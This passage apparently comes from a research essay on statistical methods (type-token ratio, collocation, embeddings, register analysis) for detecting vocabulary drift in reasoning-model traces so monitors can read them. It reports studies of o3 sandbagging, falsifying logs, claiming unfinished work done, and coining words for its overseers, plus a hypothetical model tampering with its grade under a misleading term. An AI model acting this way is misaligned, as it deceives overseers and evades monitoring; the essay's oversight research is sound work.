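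Another of their experiments suggests that reinforcement learning can remove a habit the model starts with. They fine-tuned a small model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait,", after which it used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not occur once in three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word vanished almost as completely when the researchers raised the length limit, which counts against the explanation that the model dropped "wait" just to finish sooner. That explanation was plausible because much of the early text had hit the original limit and received no reward.

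A rise in frequency also doesn't show whether the word matters to a monitor. More uses of "wait" could mean that a model notices more of its mistakes, or that it hesitates more often for no reason. To find out, Kou and colleagues gave the OLMo-3 checkpoints partial solutions, some with a deliberate arithmetic error and some without. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had become better at reacting to errors but also somewhat more prone to false alarms. An overseer who treats "wait" as a sign of trouble would have to recalibrate at each checkpoint, and couldn't tell in which direction from the word's frequency alone.

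## Has the vocabulary narrowed? Testing with type-token ratio

Keyness compares words one at a time. Training could also leave a model using fewer different words overall. The simplest measure of this is the type-token ratio (TTR), the number of types in a text divided by the number of tokens. R1-Zero's "aha moment" line has nine types and eleven tokens, so its TTR is 0.82.

TTR falls as a text gets longer, because a writer keeps reusing common words and introduces new ones less and less often. Heaps' law describes the slowdown:

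types = K · N^β

where N is the number of tokens, and K and β are constants fitted to the text. Suppose K is 10 and β is 0.6. A 500-word trace then has about 416 types and a TTR of 0.83, while a 10,000-word trace has about 2,512 types and a TTR of 0.25. The model's habits are the same in both.

Reinforcement learning often lengthens traces, so TTR will often fall during training even if the model's choice of words stays the same. But when *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas, its traces rapidly became shorter, which would tend to inflate their TTR.

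*Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) compares 957 debates that business students held with an AI opponent, either by typing or by speaking. In one typed debate the student used 384 words, with a TTR of 0.40, while in a spoken one the student used 762 words, with a TTR of 0.28. If β is 0.6, the typed debate's TTR would have fallen to about 0.30 at 762 words, so length could account for most of the gap.

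Across the whole set, the spoken debates were more repetitive even when adjusted for length, yet they covered a wider range of ideas. Similarly, a model that repeats its words more is not necessarily considering fewer approaches.

### Three measures that correct for length

Linguists have tried to correct TTR for text length by using the square root of the token count or taking logarithms. *Words by the tail*, a study of scholarly titles, concludes that these formulas only change the shape of the curve relating TTR to length, and that the only successful strategy is to measure samples of a fixed size.

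The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) is the average TTR across all windows of a fixed length, each starting one word after the last. For example, with a window of four words, o3's nine words "but vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" give six windows with TTRs of 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75, so the MATTR is 0.75. A real study would use a longer window, often 50 words.

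The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) fixes the ratio and lets the length vary. Starting with the first ten words, it extends a segment until the TTR drops below a threshold, usually 0.72, and then begins a new segment. The leftover words at the end count as a fraction of a segment. The procedure runs once forwards and once backwards, and *PSI-Bench* (2026), which tests simulated patients, gives the result as

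MTLD = ½ · ( N / F_forward + N / F_backward )

where F is the number of segments. If a 1,000-word trace gives 12.5 segments forwards and 12.8 backwards, its MTLD is about 79 words.

HD-D, named after the hypergeometric distribution, estimates the TTR of a random sample of n words from the text, usually 42:

HD-D = (1 / n) · Σ_w [ 1 − C(N − f_w, n) / C(N, n) ]

Here f_w is the number of times word w occurs, and C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n words from N. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the sample contains w at least once. In a 1,000-word trace, that probability is 0.042 for a word that occurs once and about 0.58 for one that occurs 20 times.

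These measures largely solve the problem of text length, but their results depend on the window, threshold or sample size. Bestgen's *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* found that changing the setting could reverse which of two texts scored as more diverse. Published studies also use different settings. *Measurement of Lexical Diversity in Children's Spoken Language* found MATTR windows from 17 to 100 words, and *Three Buddhist Vocabularies* (2026) used 500. A researcher should choose the setting before looking at the checkpoints, then repeat the analysis with other settings.

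HD-D gives more weight to rare words when the sample is larger. If "marinade" appears once in a 1,000-word trace, it has a 4% chance of being in a sample of 42 words, the conventional size, and a 50% chance of being in a sample of 500. The conventional size is therefore a poor choice for finding odd vocabulary.

### Which measure suits a reasoning trace

Formulas can raise or lower all three measures. If symbols count as words, "x + y = 12, so x = 12 − y" has only seven types in eleven tokens, whereas each new number in a calculation adds a type. This is another reason to measure the prose separately.

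MATTR with a 50-word window is probably the best main measure for that prose. *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* (Bestgen, 2025) recommends it for following changes within a long text, but questions its use as an overall score because words near the ends fall in fewer windows. With a 50-word window this affects 98 words, which is about 1% of a 10,000-word trace but nearly half of a 200-word trace.

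HD-D is a useful second measure because it ignores word order. If a model repeats its opening paragraph 5,000 words later, HD-D will detect the repetition but MATTR won't. MTLD is less suitable for traces that alternate between prose and symbols because it is unstable on texts shorter than about 100 words, and many of the prose passages between formulas will be shorter than that.

All three can rise when a model starts to write in notes. "The area of the square is the square of the side" has a TTR of 0.55, while "Area: side squared" has a TTR of 1. The shorter version omits words that English repeats often, such as "the" and "of", but doesn't use a wider vocabulary. Measuring grammatical words and content words separately would reveal this.

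*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) used three such measures, MATTR, MTLD and word entropy, to track vocabulary across 14,262 papers from 44 years of a computing conference. The vocabulary became more varied, although people had expected AI writing tools to make the prose more uniform.

### Catching loops

An average over a whole trace can hide a loop. Suppose a 10,000-word trace has a MATTR of 0.80, except for 500 consecutive words in which the model writes only "disclaim". The loop lowers the trace's MATTR to about 0.76, but switching to a different problem might cause a similar drop. A 50-word window inside the loop has a TTR of 0.02, so a researcher should report the lowest window TTR in each trace as well as the average.

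Repeated n-grams give a more direct test. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and the repeated share is

1 − (different n-grams / all n-grams)

The six words "overshadow illusions overshadow illusions overshadow illusions" contain five two-word sequences, only two of them different, so the repeated share is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Short sequences such as "let me check" recur in any long piece of reasoning, so sequences of eight or more words are better for finding loops, once the researcher has removed text copied from the problem.

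Compression can measure repetition without dividing the text into words. A program such as gzip replaces a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so a looping trace shrinks much more than ordinary prose and has a higher compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size). The ratio would also reflect repeated punctuation, which most word counts discard. One commenter on 1a3orn's post noticed that METR's GPT-5 traces contained many blocks of dots, nearly all exactly 16 dots long.

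Word entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its tokens over its types:

H = −Σ_w p_w · log₂ p_w

where p_w is word w's share of the tokens. Four words used equally often give 2 bits. If one of them makes up 97% of the text and the others 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. Like HD-D, word entropy ignores order, so it can't tell a loop from a word that recurs throughout the trace. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, therefore also counted how often a word recurs within 20 words of its last use. Repeated n-grams, compression ratio and word entropy all depend on length, so they need an equal stretch of text from every trace.

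### Variety between traces

A model could write the same varied 1,000-word trace every time it sees a problem. Each trace would score high on MATTR, even though the traces would be identical. To detect this, a researcher has to sample many attempts at the same problem and compare them.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) does this with the Jaccard distance between the word pairs in two traces:

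distance = 1 − (pairs in both / pairs in either)

The study used only correct answers and cut every trace to its first 128 words, which removes the effects of accuracy and length. After 75 steps of reinforcement learning, the average distance between traces was 0.74 for a small Qwen model first fine-tuned on diverse traces and 0.64 for one fine-tuned on similar traces. If each opening contained 100 different word pairs, two openings would share about 41 pairs at a distance of 0.74 and 53 at 0.64. The examples a model sees before reinforcement learning can therefore still affect how varied its wording is afterwards, at least in a short run.

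Variety within traces can change independently of variety between them. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave a large Qwen model examples of filler text, such as lists of colours, and trained it on arithmetic. On multiplication, the model had settled on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet after about 30 training steps. On multi-step problems, it was still changing its filler late in training. A list of 50 different fruits has a TTR of 1, the highest possible, even if every trace contains the same list and none of it is arithmetic.

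### The entropy of the next token

The model's uncertainty about each token differs from the variety of words in the finished text. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the entropy of those probabilities is high when many tokens are plausible. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03 nats. If training changes them to 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, it falls to 0.39. Reinforcement learning often lowers entropy because it repeatedly raises the probability of text from successful attempts.

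Low next-token entropy doesn't imply a small vocabulary. Entropy is low when a model gets stuck repeating a phrase, but also when it recites a memorized poem, which may use many different words.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, cite work by Mohammadi in which training on human preferences lowered token-level entropy. They also compared methods for detecting which problems a model had seen during RLVR. A method based on token entropy scored 0.51 on average, where 0.5 is chance, while one based on textual similarity between the model's attempts scored 0.70.

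Average entropy could also fall while a model tries more strategies, if the model becomes more certain about its algebra. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that common, low-level tokens dominate the average. In that study, the variety of phrases for planning and strategy rose along with trace length and accuracy.

### What the measurements show so far

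No one appears to have published TTR, MTLD or HD-D for reasoning traces by training step. The closest work is by Zhang and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, using two RLVR algorithms and no penalty for departing from the starting model. At several checkpoints, they sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training problems and counted the distinct sequences of one to five tokens, correcting for length.

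Length-corrected type-token ratio (TTR) fell steadily under both algorithms, for responses to the same problem and across the whole set. Correction formulas have often failed to remove the effect of length from TTR, so longer responses might account for some of the decline. Two other measures, of logical and semantic variety among responses to the same problem, also fell, so length probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

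Zhang and colleagues then looked at three-word sequences that appeared in at least half of the responses to a problem. The ones that carried mathematical reasoning increased fastest:

| Recurring reasoning sequences, by training step | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems used in training | 856 | 2,240 | 3,817 | 4,673 |
| Other problems | 840 | 1,684 | 2,639 | 3,476 |

These are raw counts, and a longer response has more chances to include any given sequence. But length can't easily explain why the count rose more on the training problems. A study of drift should therefore use problems the model hasn't trained on, or it will overstate how much the model's language has narrowed in general.

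Stock phrases such as "To solve this problem" increased more slowly, so the algebra accounted for much of the narrowing. This should be harmless to an overseer, who can follow a standard derivation at least as easily as an unusual one. The narrowing would still count as drift under Sullivan and Koller's definition, which penalises a model for no longer writing things that people write.

Other results suggest that the effect on vocabulary depends on what developers reward. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning made "lexically rich reasoning wording" more common in traces, and adding rewards for reasoning quality then made it less common. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, 119 of 128 ideas sampled late in training were versions of the same two, a collapse in content that a vocabulary measure might have underestimated.

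Models' answers don't necessarily become less varied over time. Kendro and colleagues compared 240 essays by people with 120 by four ChatGPT models. The models' vocabulary was more varied than people's, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, had the highest moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR). But these were short essays on one topic, and the reasoning traces behind them could have been quite different.

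### Does a private language follow Zipf's law?

1a3orn proposes testing for a new language by checking whether its word frequencies fit the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, C / (r + b)^a, where r is a word's rank.

The arithmetic of random typing explains why it fits too. Suppose someone presses 26 letter keys and a space bar at random, all equally often. Each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer, but there are 26 times as many possible words of the new length. Moving down the ranking by a factor of 26 therefore divides the frequency by about 27. This is a power law with an exponent of

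a = ln 27 / ln 26 ≈ 1.01

which is very close to the classic value of 1 for human language, although the words mean nothing.

The constant b makes the test even easier to pass. If a is 1, raising b from 0 to 10 raises the expected frequency of the second most common word from half of the first's to 92% of it, so the law can fit a trace in which a loop repeats several words almost equally often. An o3 trace is also mostly ordinary English, so fitting the law to the whole trace mainly tests the ordinary words. The odd words alone may be too few to fit a curve with three constants.

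In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) deliberately created a private language by giving models 64 new tokens with no prior meaning and training them to reason in short sequences of these tokens before answering. Some tokens were already more common than others before reinforcement learning, which then made the frequencies roughly follow a power law, with one token far more common than the rest. On a set of mathematics problems, a Qwen model answered 90.6% correctly with its sequences intact and 82.8% when the researchers shuffled the tokens.

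The result fits 1a3orn's prediction, since a useful private language did develop a Zipf-like curve. But the test ignores token order. Shuffling a sequence leaves the frequency of every token unchanged, so the intact and shuffled sequences had exactly the same curve even though one set was clearly more useful to the model.

### Telling the patterns apart

No single measure can distinguish looping from a narrower stock of phrases or from new coinages, but a combination might. On the same problems, with equal stretches of prose, a researcher would expect roughly these changes:

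| Measure | Looping | Narrower stock of phrases | New coinages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest MATTR window in a trace | Sharp fall | Little change | Little change |
| Repeated sequences of eight or more words in a trace | Sharp rise | Small rise | Little change |
| Compression ratio of a single trace | Sharp rise | Small rise | Little change |
| Jaccard distance between traces | Falls if the same loops recur | Falls | Rises at first, then falls if the coinages spread |
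| Words absent from the first checkpoint | Few | Few | Many, across many traces |

The measure in the last row requires the model's own earlier traces, because most of o3's odd words are in the dictionary. None of the measures would detect a change in a familiar word's meaning.

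## Have familiar words changed meaning? Testing with collocation

A familiar word with a new meaning can mislead a monitor without making the trace look strange. Suppose the payroll program in the earlier example has a component named "aggregator" that adds up each employee's hours, but the coding model has come to use the word for whatever combines its test results into a grade. Its trace reads "Adjust what the aggregator sees, then finish." A monitor that takes "aggregator" to mean the payroll component passes this as a routine repair, although the model is planning to tamper with its own grade. If the trace had used "marinade", the monitor would have had a reason to look closer.

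A frequency list can't show that a word has changed meaning. If the model writes "aggregator" 200 times per million words at every checkpoint, the log ratio is zero, even if the share of uses that refer to the grade has risen from none to half.

Corpus linguists look for changes in a word's meaning by examining its collocates, the words that occur near it more often than expected by chance. The word "aggregator" should occur near "hours" and "overtime" when it refers to part of a payroll program, but near "score" and "pass" when it refers to something that hands out grades. If a word's collocates change from one checkpoint to the next, its meaning may have changed too.

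### Measuring a word's company

The researcher chooses a window, such as five words on either side, and counts how often a second word falls inside it. Suppose the first word occurs x times in a corpus of N words, the second occurs y times, and the window has w positions in total. If the words were scattered at random, the expected number of co-occurrences would be

E = x · y · w / N

Mutual information (MI) compares the observed number, O, with this expectation. A different score, logDice, compares it with the frequencies of the two words:

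MI = log₂( O / E )

logDice = 14 + log₂( 2O / (x + y) )

Suppose that in a million words of traces "watchers" occurs 50 times, "score" occurs 2,000 times, and the two occur within five words of each other 20 times. The windows around "watchers" cover 500 positions, and one word in 500 is "score", so chance would produce about one co-occurrence. Then

MI = log₂( 20 / 1 ) ≈ 4.3

logDice = 14 + log₂( 40 / 2,050 ) ≈ 8.3

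The two words occur together about 20 times as often as they would by chance. Some formulas for MI leave out the window size. The expected count in RKorAPClient's *association-score-functions* documentation includes it, but the formula in *A Lexicographer-Friendly Association Score* (Rychlý, 2008) does not, and would give an MI of about 7.6 for the same counts. A researcher therefore has to use the same formula for every checkpoint.

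Rychlý designed logDice to be easy to interpret. Two words that never occur apart get the maximum score of 14. If one pair scores a point higher than another, its words occur together twice as often, relative to their frequencies. The score doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so Sketch Engine's developers recommend it for comparing corpora in their analysis tool.

But logDice depends on how common the words are, which is a problem when a word is spreading during training. Suppose "watchers" rises from 50 uses to 500, "score" stays at 2,000, and 40% of the uses of "watchers" still have "score" nearby. MI stays at 4.3, but logDice rises from 8.3 to 11.4 even though that percentage hasn't changed. A study of checkpoints should therefore also report the percentage of a word's uses that have the other word nearby.

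Rare words cause problems for both scores. When Rychlý listed the collocates of "break" in the British National Corpus, MI ranked "spell-wall" first, with five co-occurrences, and "hoodoo" third, with three. The Dice coefficient, which logDice is based on, ranked "down" and "silence" highest, with 2,472 and 327 co-occurrences.

logDice is less reliable when the word under study is itself rare. Suppose "tollbooth" occurs once in the million words of traces and happens to be near "watchers". Its MI is about 11.0 and its logDice about 9.3, so on either score this one coincidence outranks the 20 co-occurrences with "score". A sensible minimum might be five co-occurrences in five different traces, which would also stop one looping trace from creating a collocate by itself.

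### Comparing neighbours between checkpoints

*Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) uses changes in a word's neighbours to study the history of languages. In its English data, "plane" lost modifiers such as "horizontal" and "vertical" and gained "military" and "American" as its main meaning shifted from a flat surface to an aircraft. A researcher can tell from the list of lost and gained modifiers how the word's meaning changed.

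To put a number on the change, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P and Q are the word's neighbours in the two periods, expressed as shares, and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD = ½ · D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · D_KL(Q ‖ M)

With base-2 logarithms, the JSD is 0 when a word's collocates have the same distribution at both checkpoints and 1 when the two checkpoints share no collocates. Suppose 80% of the collocates of "watchers" at an early checkpoint are about guards and patrols and 20% are about scoring, while at a late checkpoint the shares are 30% and 70%. The JSD between the checkpoints, calculated from these shares, is about 0.19.

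Phan-Tat and colleagues used a parser to find words grammatically linked to the target, such as its adjectives or the verbs it is the subject of. They chose this over a window of nearby words because a window's size is arbitrary and it picks up unrelated words. For "watchers", the parser would separate what the watchers do ("check", "penalise") from the other words in the sentence.

They tested the method on SemEval-2020 Task 1, a benchmark in English, German, Latin and Swedish that ranks words by how much human annotators thought their meaning had changed. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the annotators' ranking, and 0 means no relation to it. The basic method scored only 0.096 on average. Ignoring neighbours that occurred just once raised this to 0.229, further evidence that rare words can make the results much less accurate. The best system based on embeddings scored 0.583.

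The grammatical method might do worse still on reasoning traces. In English, its best version scored 0.277 when the researchers matched the target words to the benchmark's own annotation, but about zero when they used the parser's annotation. Parsers are trained on fairly normal sentences, and o3 writes things like "They can inspect vantage of conversation". A plain window is cruder, but it doesn't depend on parsing such sentences correctly.

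A word's neighbours vary from sample to sample, and they vary more when the samples are small. As with keyness, a researcher can estimate this noise by comparing two random halves of the data from one checkpoint. The comparison between checkpoints should use samples the same size as those halves. Otherwise, a word that only became more common could seem to have changed its meaning.

### Comparing whole contexts

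Collocation treats "score", "grade" and "points" as unrelated words, so it can miss a pattern spread thinly over all three. Contextual embeddings reduce this problem. A language model, here called the encoder, turns each occurrence of a word into a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. Similar uses should get similar numbers even if they share no neighbouring words. Every checkpoint needs the same encoder, because a change in the encoder could look like a change in how the word is used.

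Researchers then need a way to compare two sets of embeddings. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, argue that the usual measures can hide a new sense while it is still uncommon. One of these, average pairwise distance, compares every early use with every late one. Their alternative, average minimum distance (AMD), finds the closest match for each use:

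AMD(late → early) = average over late uses of the distance to the nearest early use

Suppose two uses in the same sense are typically 0.10 apart, each use is 0.02 from its closest match in the same sense, and uses in different senses are 0.80 apart. At the early checkpoint, every use of "watchers" has the old sense, and at the late checkpoint, a tenth of uses have a new sense. The average pairwise distance rises from 0.10 to 0.17. AMD from late to early rises from 0.02 to about 0.10, because the new uses have no close match. AMD from early to late stays at 0.02, because every early use still has a close match. Together, the two AMD values show that the word has gained a sense without losing the old one, which is what a monitor needs to know about "aggregator".

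On benchmarks in seven languages, a version of this measure that pairs uses one to one reached an average correlation of 0.694 with human rankings, compared with 0.635 for average pairwise distance. The 0.694 result used an encoder trained to distinguish word senses and some compression of the embeddings. With the same measure and compression, multilingual encoders without such training reached 0.526. Encoders also learn from human text, and nobody has shown how well they handle senses that no human uses.

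Searching the entire vocabulary is more likely to produce false alarms than testing a chosen list of words. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite work by Umarova and colleagues, who found that many of the highest-scoring words in such a search reflected a change of topic or subject area rather than a change of meaning. A model that starts writing about software more often could easily produce the same false alarms.

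Kou and colleagues have already applied embeddings to a training run, though only to the word "wait". They clustered its uses in OLMo-3's traces and compared their distribution across the clusters before and after RL-Zero. The JSD was 0.05, against a noise level of 0.002. In the other OLMo-3 series, where reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, the change in the word's usage stayed at the noise level.

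On one problem that the model solved at several checkpoints, the base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?" and the final model wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1." The base model used "wait" to question a result, and the final model also used it to restate values that were already right. But over the same run the model often dropped the comma after "wait", and its sentences beginning with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. An encoder may also respond to punctuation and sentence length, so a JSD of 0.05 shows a change in usage but doesn't establish a change in meaning.

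### Asking people what a word means

Collocation and embeddings can only suggest that a word's meaning has changed, so someone has to read examples to check. The annotators for SemEval-2020 judged whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. For reasoning traces, some pairs would combine an early use with a late one, and others would take both uses from a single checkpoint. Annotators would see the uses in random order, without knowing which checkpoint each came from. If the sense differs more often in early–late pairs than in single-checkpoint pairs, the word's meaning has changed.

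Kou and colleagues did a small version of this with ten annotators who had PhD-level training. The annotators judged that only 2 of 27 uses of "wait" from OLMo-3's pretraining stage were reflective, meaning that the model was reconsidering something, compared with 15 of 27 after mid-training. So the word's typical use changed as it became common, but nearly half the later uses still weren't reflective, and a count of "wait" would have included those too.

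A language model used for labelling can look adequate on average and still be wrong about drift. In the same audit, the panel and two models also labelled whether each of 60 sentences revised an earlier step. One model agreed with the panel reasonably well overall (κ = 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but its labels showed the opposite trend. According to the panel, the share of revisions rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% late in reinforcement learning. By the model's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because the model labelled far too many sentences in the early text as revisions. The other model came close to the panel's figures. People should therefore check a model's labels at both ends of the run.

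Human labels also have limits. If annotators find the new sense in 20 of 100 uses, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 29%. A word's ordinary sense can also mislead annotators, just as it can mislead a monitor. Annotators should therefore see the prompt and a good deal of the trace, and they need a "can't tell" option.

### The words o3 used for its overseers

The best evidence that familiar words change meaning during reinforcement learning comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which Apollo Research and OpenAI published in March 2026. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model was given. For example, a model might refrain from cheating on a coding task because hidden tests could catch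 it, even though nobody has mentioned any.

Over this part of training, the share of alignment-evaluation traces in which o3 remarked that it seemed to be in a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the run did not include alignment tasks. In capabilities evaluations the share stayed at zero, although metagaming in general rose in both kinds of evaluation. When asked directly, the model was not significantly better than before at telling evaluations from real use, which suggests that it had become more inclined to mention being tested, rather than better at recognising a test.

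The model's incentives also mattered. In one test, the researchers told the model in the prompt that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training in this version, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment.

The model's vocabulary changed along with its reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tallied words across five alignment tests and found that "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more frequent and increasingly referred to an overseer or grader outside the scenario. The model also used "Redwood", its loose term for anything related to AI safety or evaluation, alongside names like "PharmaQualityBot" and "Mine Safety", apparently while recalling similar tasks that may never have existed.

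The researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review, since a comparison with web text picks out odder words such as "disclaim".

Published excerpts from the same training run also suggest that the odd words sometimes carry meaning. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the prompt warned the model that people would review its reasoning if it exploited a hint. The model wrote "maybe they purposely disclaim but not actually review", and later "they purposely mention to scare". "Disclaim" and "mention" both follow "they purposely", so "disclaim" probably means something like "announce" here. A reader who skipped the word, as they might in o3's loops, would miss that the model thinks the threat is a bluff. Comparing the collocates of "disclaim" inside and outside loops would show whether the model regularly uses it this way.

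The tally depends on what counts as outside the scenario, and a critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* thinks the idea makes little sense. The critic argues that any capable model will consider who produced the text it receives and why, so there is no separate scenario for it to step outside. Schoen agrees that the definition needs work, but replies that a model is doing something recognisable when it worries about a monitor the task never mentions.

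Annotators could apply a narrower rule, asking whether the prompt mentions the thing the word refers to. In the test about blocked deployment, "score" would usually count as inside the scenario because the prompt sets a threshold for it, while "watchers" would usually count as outside. This rule would let two people label the same uses the same way, though it wouldn't settle whether the reasoning is a problem.

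Even with the right glossary, the traces would be hard to follow. In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen describes them as so long, non-linear and dependent on the model's own vocabulary that they are consistent with many incompatible explanations of why it acted. Knowing what "watchers" means could help a monitor notice that the model is thinking about oversight, but the monitor might not be able to tell whether that thought determined what the model did.

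A glossary from one run may not suit the next. Sullivan and Koller trained copies of the same small models on the same problems with different random seeds, and concluded that each reinforcement learning run had drifted in its own direction. For the two models that showed drift, these copies had more trouble reading each other's traces than copies trained on written solutions did. However, outside models also had more trouble with those traces, so the traces may have been harder to read in general.

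### Why the reasoning disappeared from one test

After the capabilities run, o3 went through safety training and OpenAI released it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the last capabilities checkpoint with the released model on several tests:

| Test | Traces with metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a treatment plant's logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose to avoid losing deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
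| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |

The fall in the first row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to be honest about the logs for good reasons and so stopped thinking about who was checking. Or it may still think about who is checking but no longer write it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which explanation was right.

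The other two rows count against the idea that safety training taught o3 to keep quiet about oversight in general, since o3 still mentioned oversight in more than half of those traces. But it could have learned to keep quiet only in situations like the log test. That test strongly pushes the model towards deception by telling it that keeping the plant running is its only measure of success, so the test may resemble the examples in safety training more closely.

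A change of vocabulary could also have contributed to the fall. The language model that judged which traces contained metagaming might have missed some if o3 had switched to unfamiliar terms. Collocation can help check this. If another word in the released model's traces now appears near the words that used to surround "watchers", such as "check" and "penalise", the topic may have survived under a different name. If no word does, the topic has probably disappeared from the traces, which may itself be a warning about monitoring.

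Collocation can't show whether a model still has a thought it doesn't write down. To test that, researchers would have to vary the model's reasons to expect oversight, for instance by stating in some versions of the log test that nobody keeps the records. If the model falsified the logs much more often in those versions, while writing nothing about being watched, that would be strong evidence against the better-motives explanation.

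### Would collocation have found these words sooner?

Nobody appears to have run a collocation analysis on o3's checkpoints. It could plausibly have saved researchers some reading, because "watchers" looks odd near "score" and "penalise" but not on its own. But a new sense is hard to detect while it is rare, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

In the earlier example, "watchers" appears 50 times in a million words. If only five of those uses have the new sense, and 40% of the five have "score" nearby, that adds two co-occurrences to the one expected by chance. Chance alone would produce three or more about 8% of the time, so a search through thousands of word pairs would turn up many such cases. With ten million words, there would be about 29 co-occurrences against an expected 10, which is very unlikely to be luck. The method might well have given an early warning, but only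 if OpenAI had saved enough traces from each checkpoint.

Words that were almost absent at first are harder to test. If "aggregator" occurs three times at the first checkpoint, it has too few early neighbours for a useful comparison. The researcher could instead compare its later neighbours with those in ordinary human text, where aggregators mostly collect news or prices. This would show whether the model's sense differs from the human one, but not whether the model had ever used the word normally.

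This method would be straightforward to test on o3's saved traces, since the manual review has already identified words that changed meaning. One team would prepare a list containing "watchers", "scoreboard", "aggregator" and "Redwood", along with perhaps 200 decoys that became more frequent at about the same rate but that human annotators had found to keep their meaning. A second team, which didn't know which words were decoys, would rank the list at every checkpoint by how much each word's neighbours had changed, using the same number of uses for each word and leaving out text copied from the prompt. They would flag a word only if its change exceeded the noise level at two checkpoints in a row.

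Meanwhile, the annotators would label 100 uses of each real target at each checkpoint, or all of them if there are fewer. Collocation would have given a useful warning if it flagged "watchers" by the time the new sense made up, say, a tenth of the word's uses, without also flagging dozens of decoys. The second team should repeat the ranking with embeddings, and again with keyness alone. If a list of words that had become more frequent put "watchers" just as near the top, the words around it would have added nothing to the search, though they might still help to explain the word once someone had found it.

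The researchers could also start with plain terms for oversight, such as "grader" and "monitor", and look for words whose neighbours are becoming more like theirs. This should produce a much shorter list than searching for every word that has changed, with fewer false alarms from changes of topic. It would suit a safety team that mainly wants to know what a model currently calls its overseers. It would miss new senses unrelated to oversight, such as a private word for deleting a file, so the broader search would still be worth running.

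## What kind of text is it? Testing register and language mixing

A trace can lose its ordinary grammar while keeping its ordinary vocabulary. "Checked loop, last hour missing" uses ordinary words in their usual senses, but it reads like a hurried note. Linguists recognise a register more by its grammar than by any single word. A register profile can help show whether a model has started writing in notes, as people often do, or whether its grammar is breaking down.

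### From grammatical features to registers

The standard method is multidimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. A program counts 67 features in each text in a corpus, including pronouns, hedges such as "almost", nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") and several types of clause. Factor analysis then finds groups of features whose counts tend to rise and fall together. Biber found six groups and interpreted each as a dimension of register. The first dimension runs from involved text, such as conversation, to informational text, such as an official report.

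A text's score on a dimension depends on how far each feature is from its average in human texts:

z = (rate in this text − average rate) / standard deviation

score = Σ z (features at one end) − Σ z (features at the other end)

Suppose human texts average 20 first-person pronouns per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 10. A trace with 40 has a z-score of +2, which moves it 2 points towards the involved end. If its noun frequency is one standard deviation above average, that moves it back by 1.

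Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used these scores to compare 16 models with human writers. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text and compared its continuation with the rest of the original. Most models moved the English texts towards the informational end. But the human texts also shifted in register, becoming 1.5 points more informational on average from the first part to the second. Milička and colleagues therefore divided each model's shift by the standard error of the shift within the human texts.

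The same idea would work for checkpoints, using repeated samples from one checkpoint to estimate the noise. If late traces are 3 points more informational than early ones, the shift is 15 times the noise when the standard error is 0.2, but only twice the noise when it is 1.5. Like log-likelihood, this ratio grows with the amount of text, so the researcher should also report the shift in points.

Register can also change within a trace. A participant in the LessWrong debate noticed that DeepSeek-V3.2 begins with fairly complete sentences and later becomes more clipped, with fewer forms of the verb "to be". A later checkpoint that writes longer traces would therefore produce more clipped text, even if it wrote the first 1,000 words exactly as before. Comparing openings and endings separately across checkpoints would avoid mistaking this effect of length for a change in register.

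### Choosing human texts for comparison

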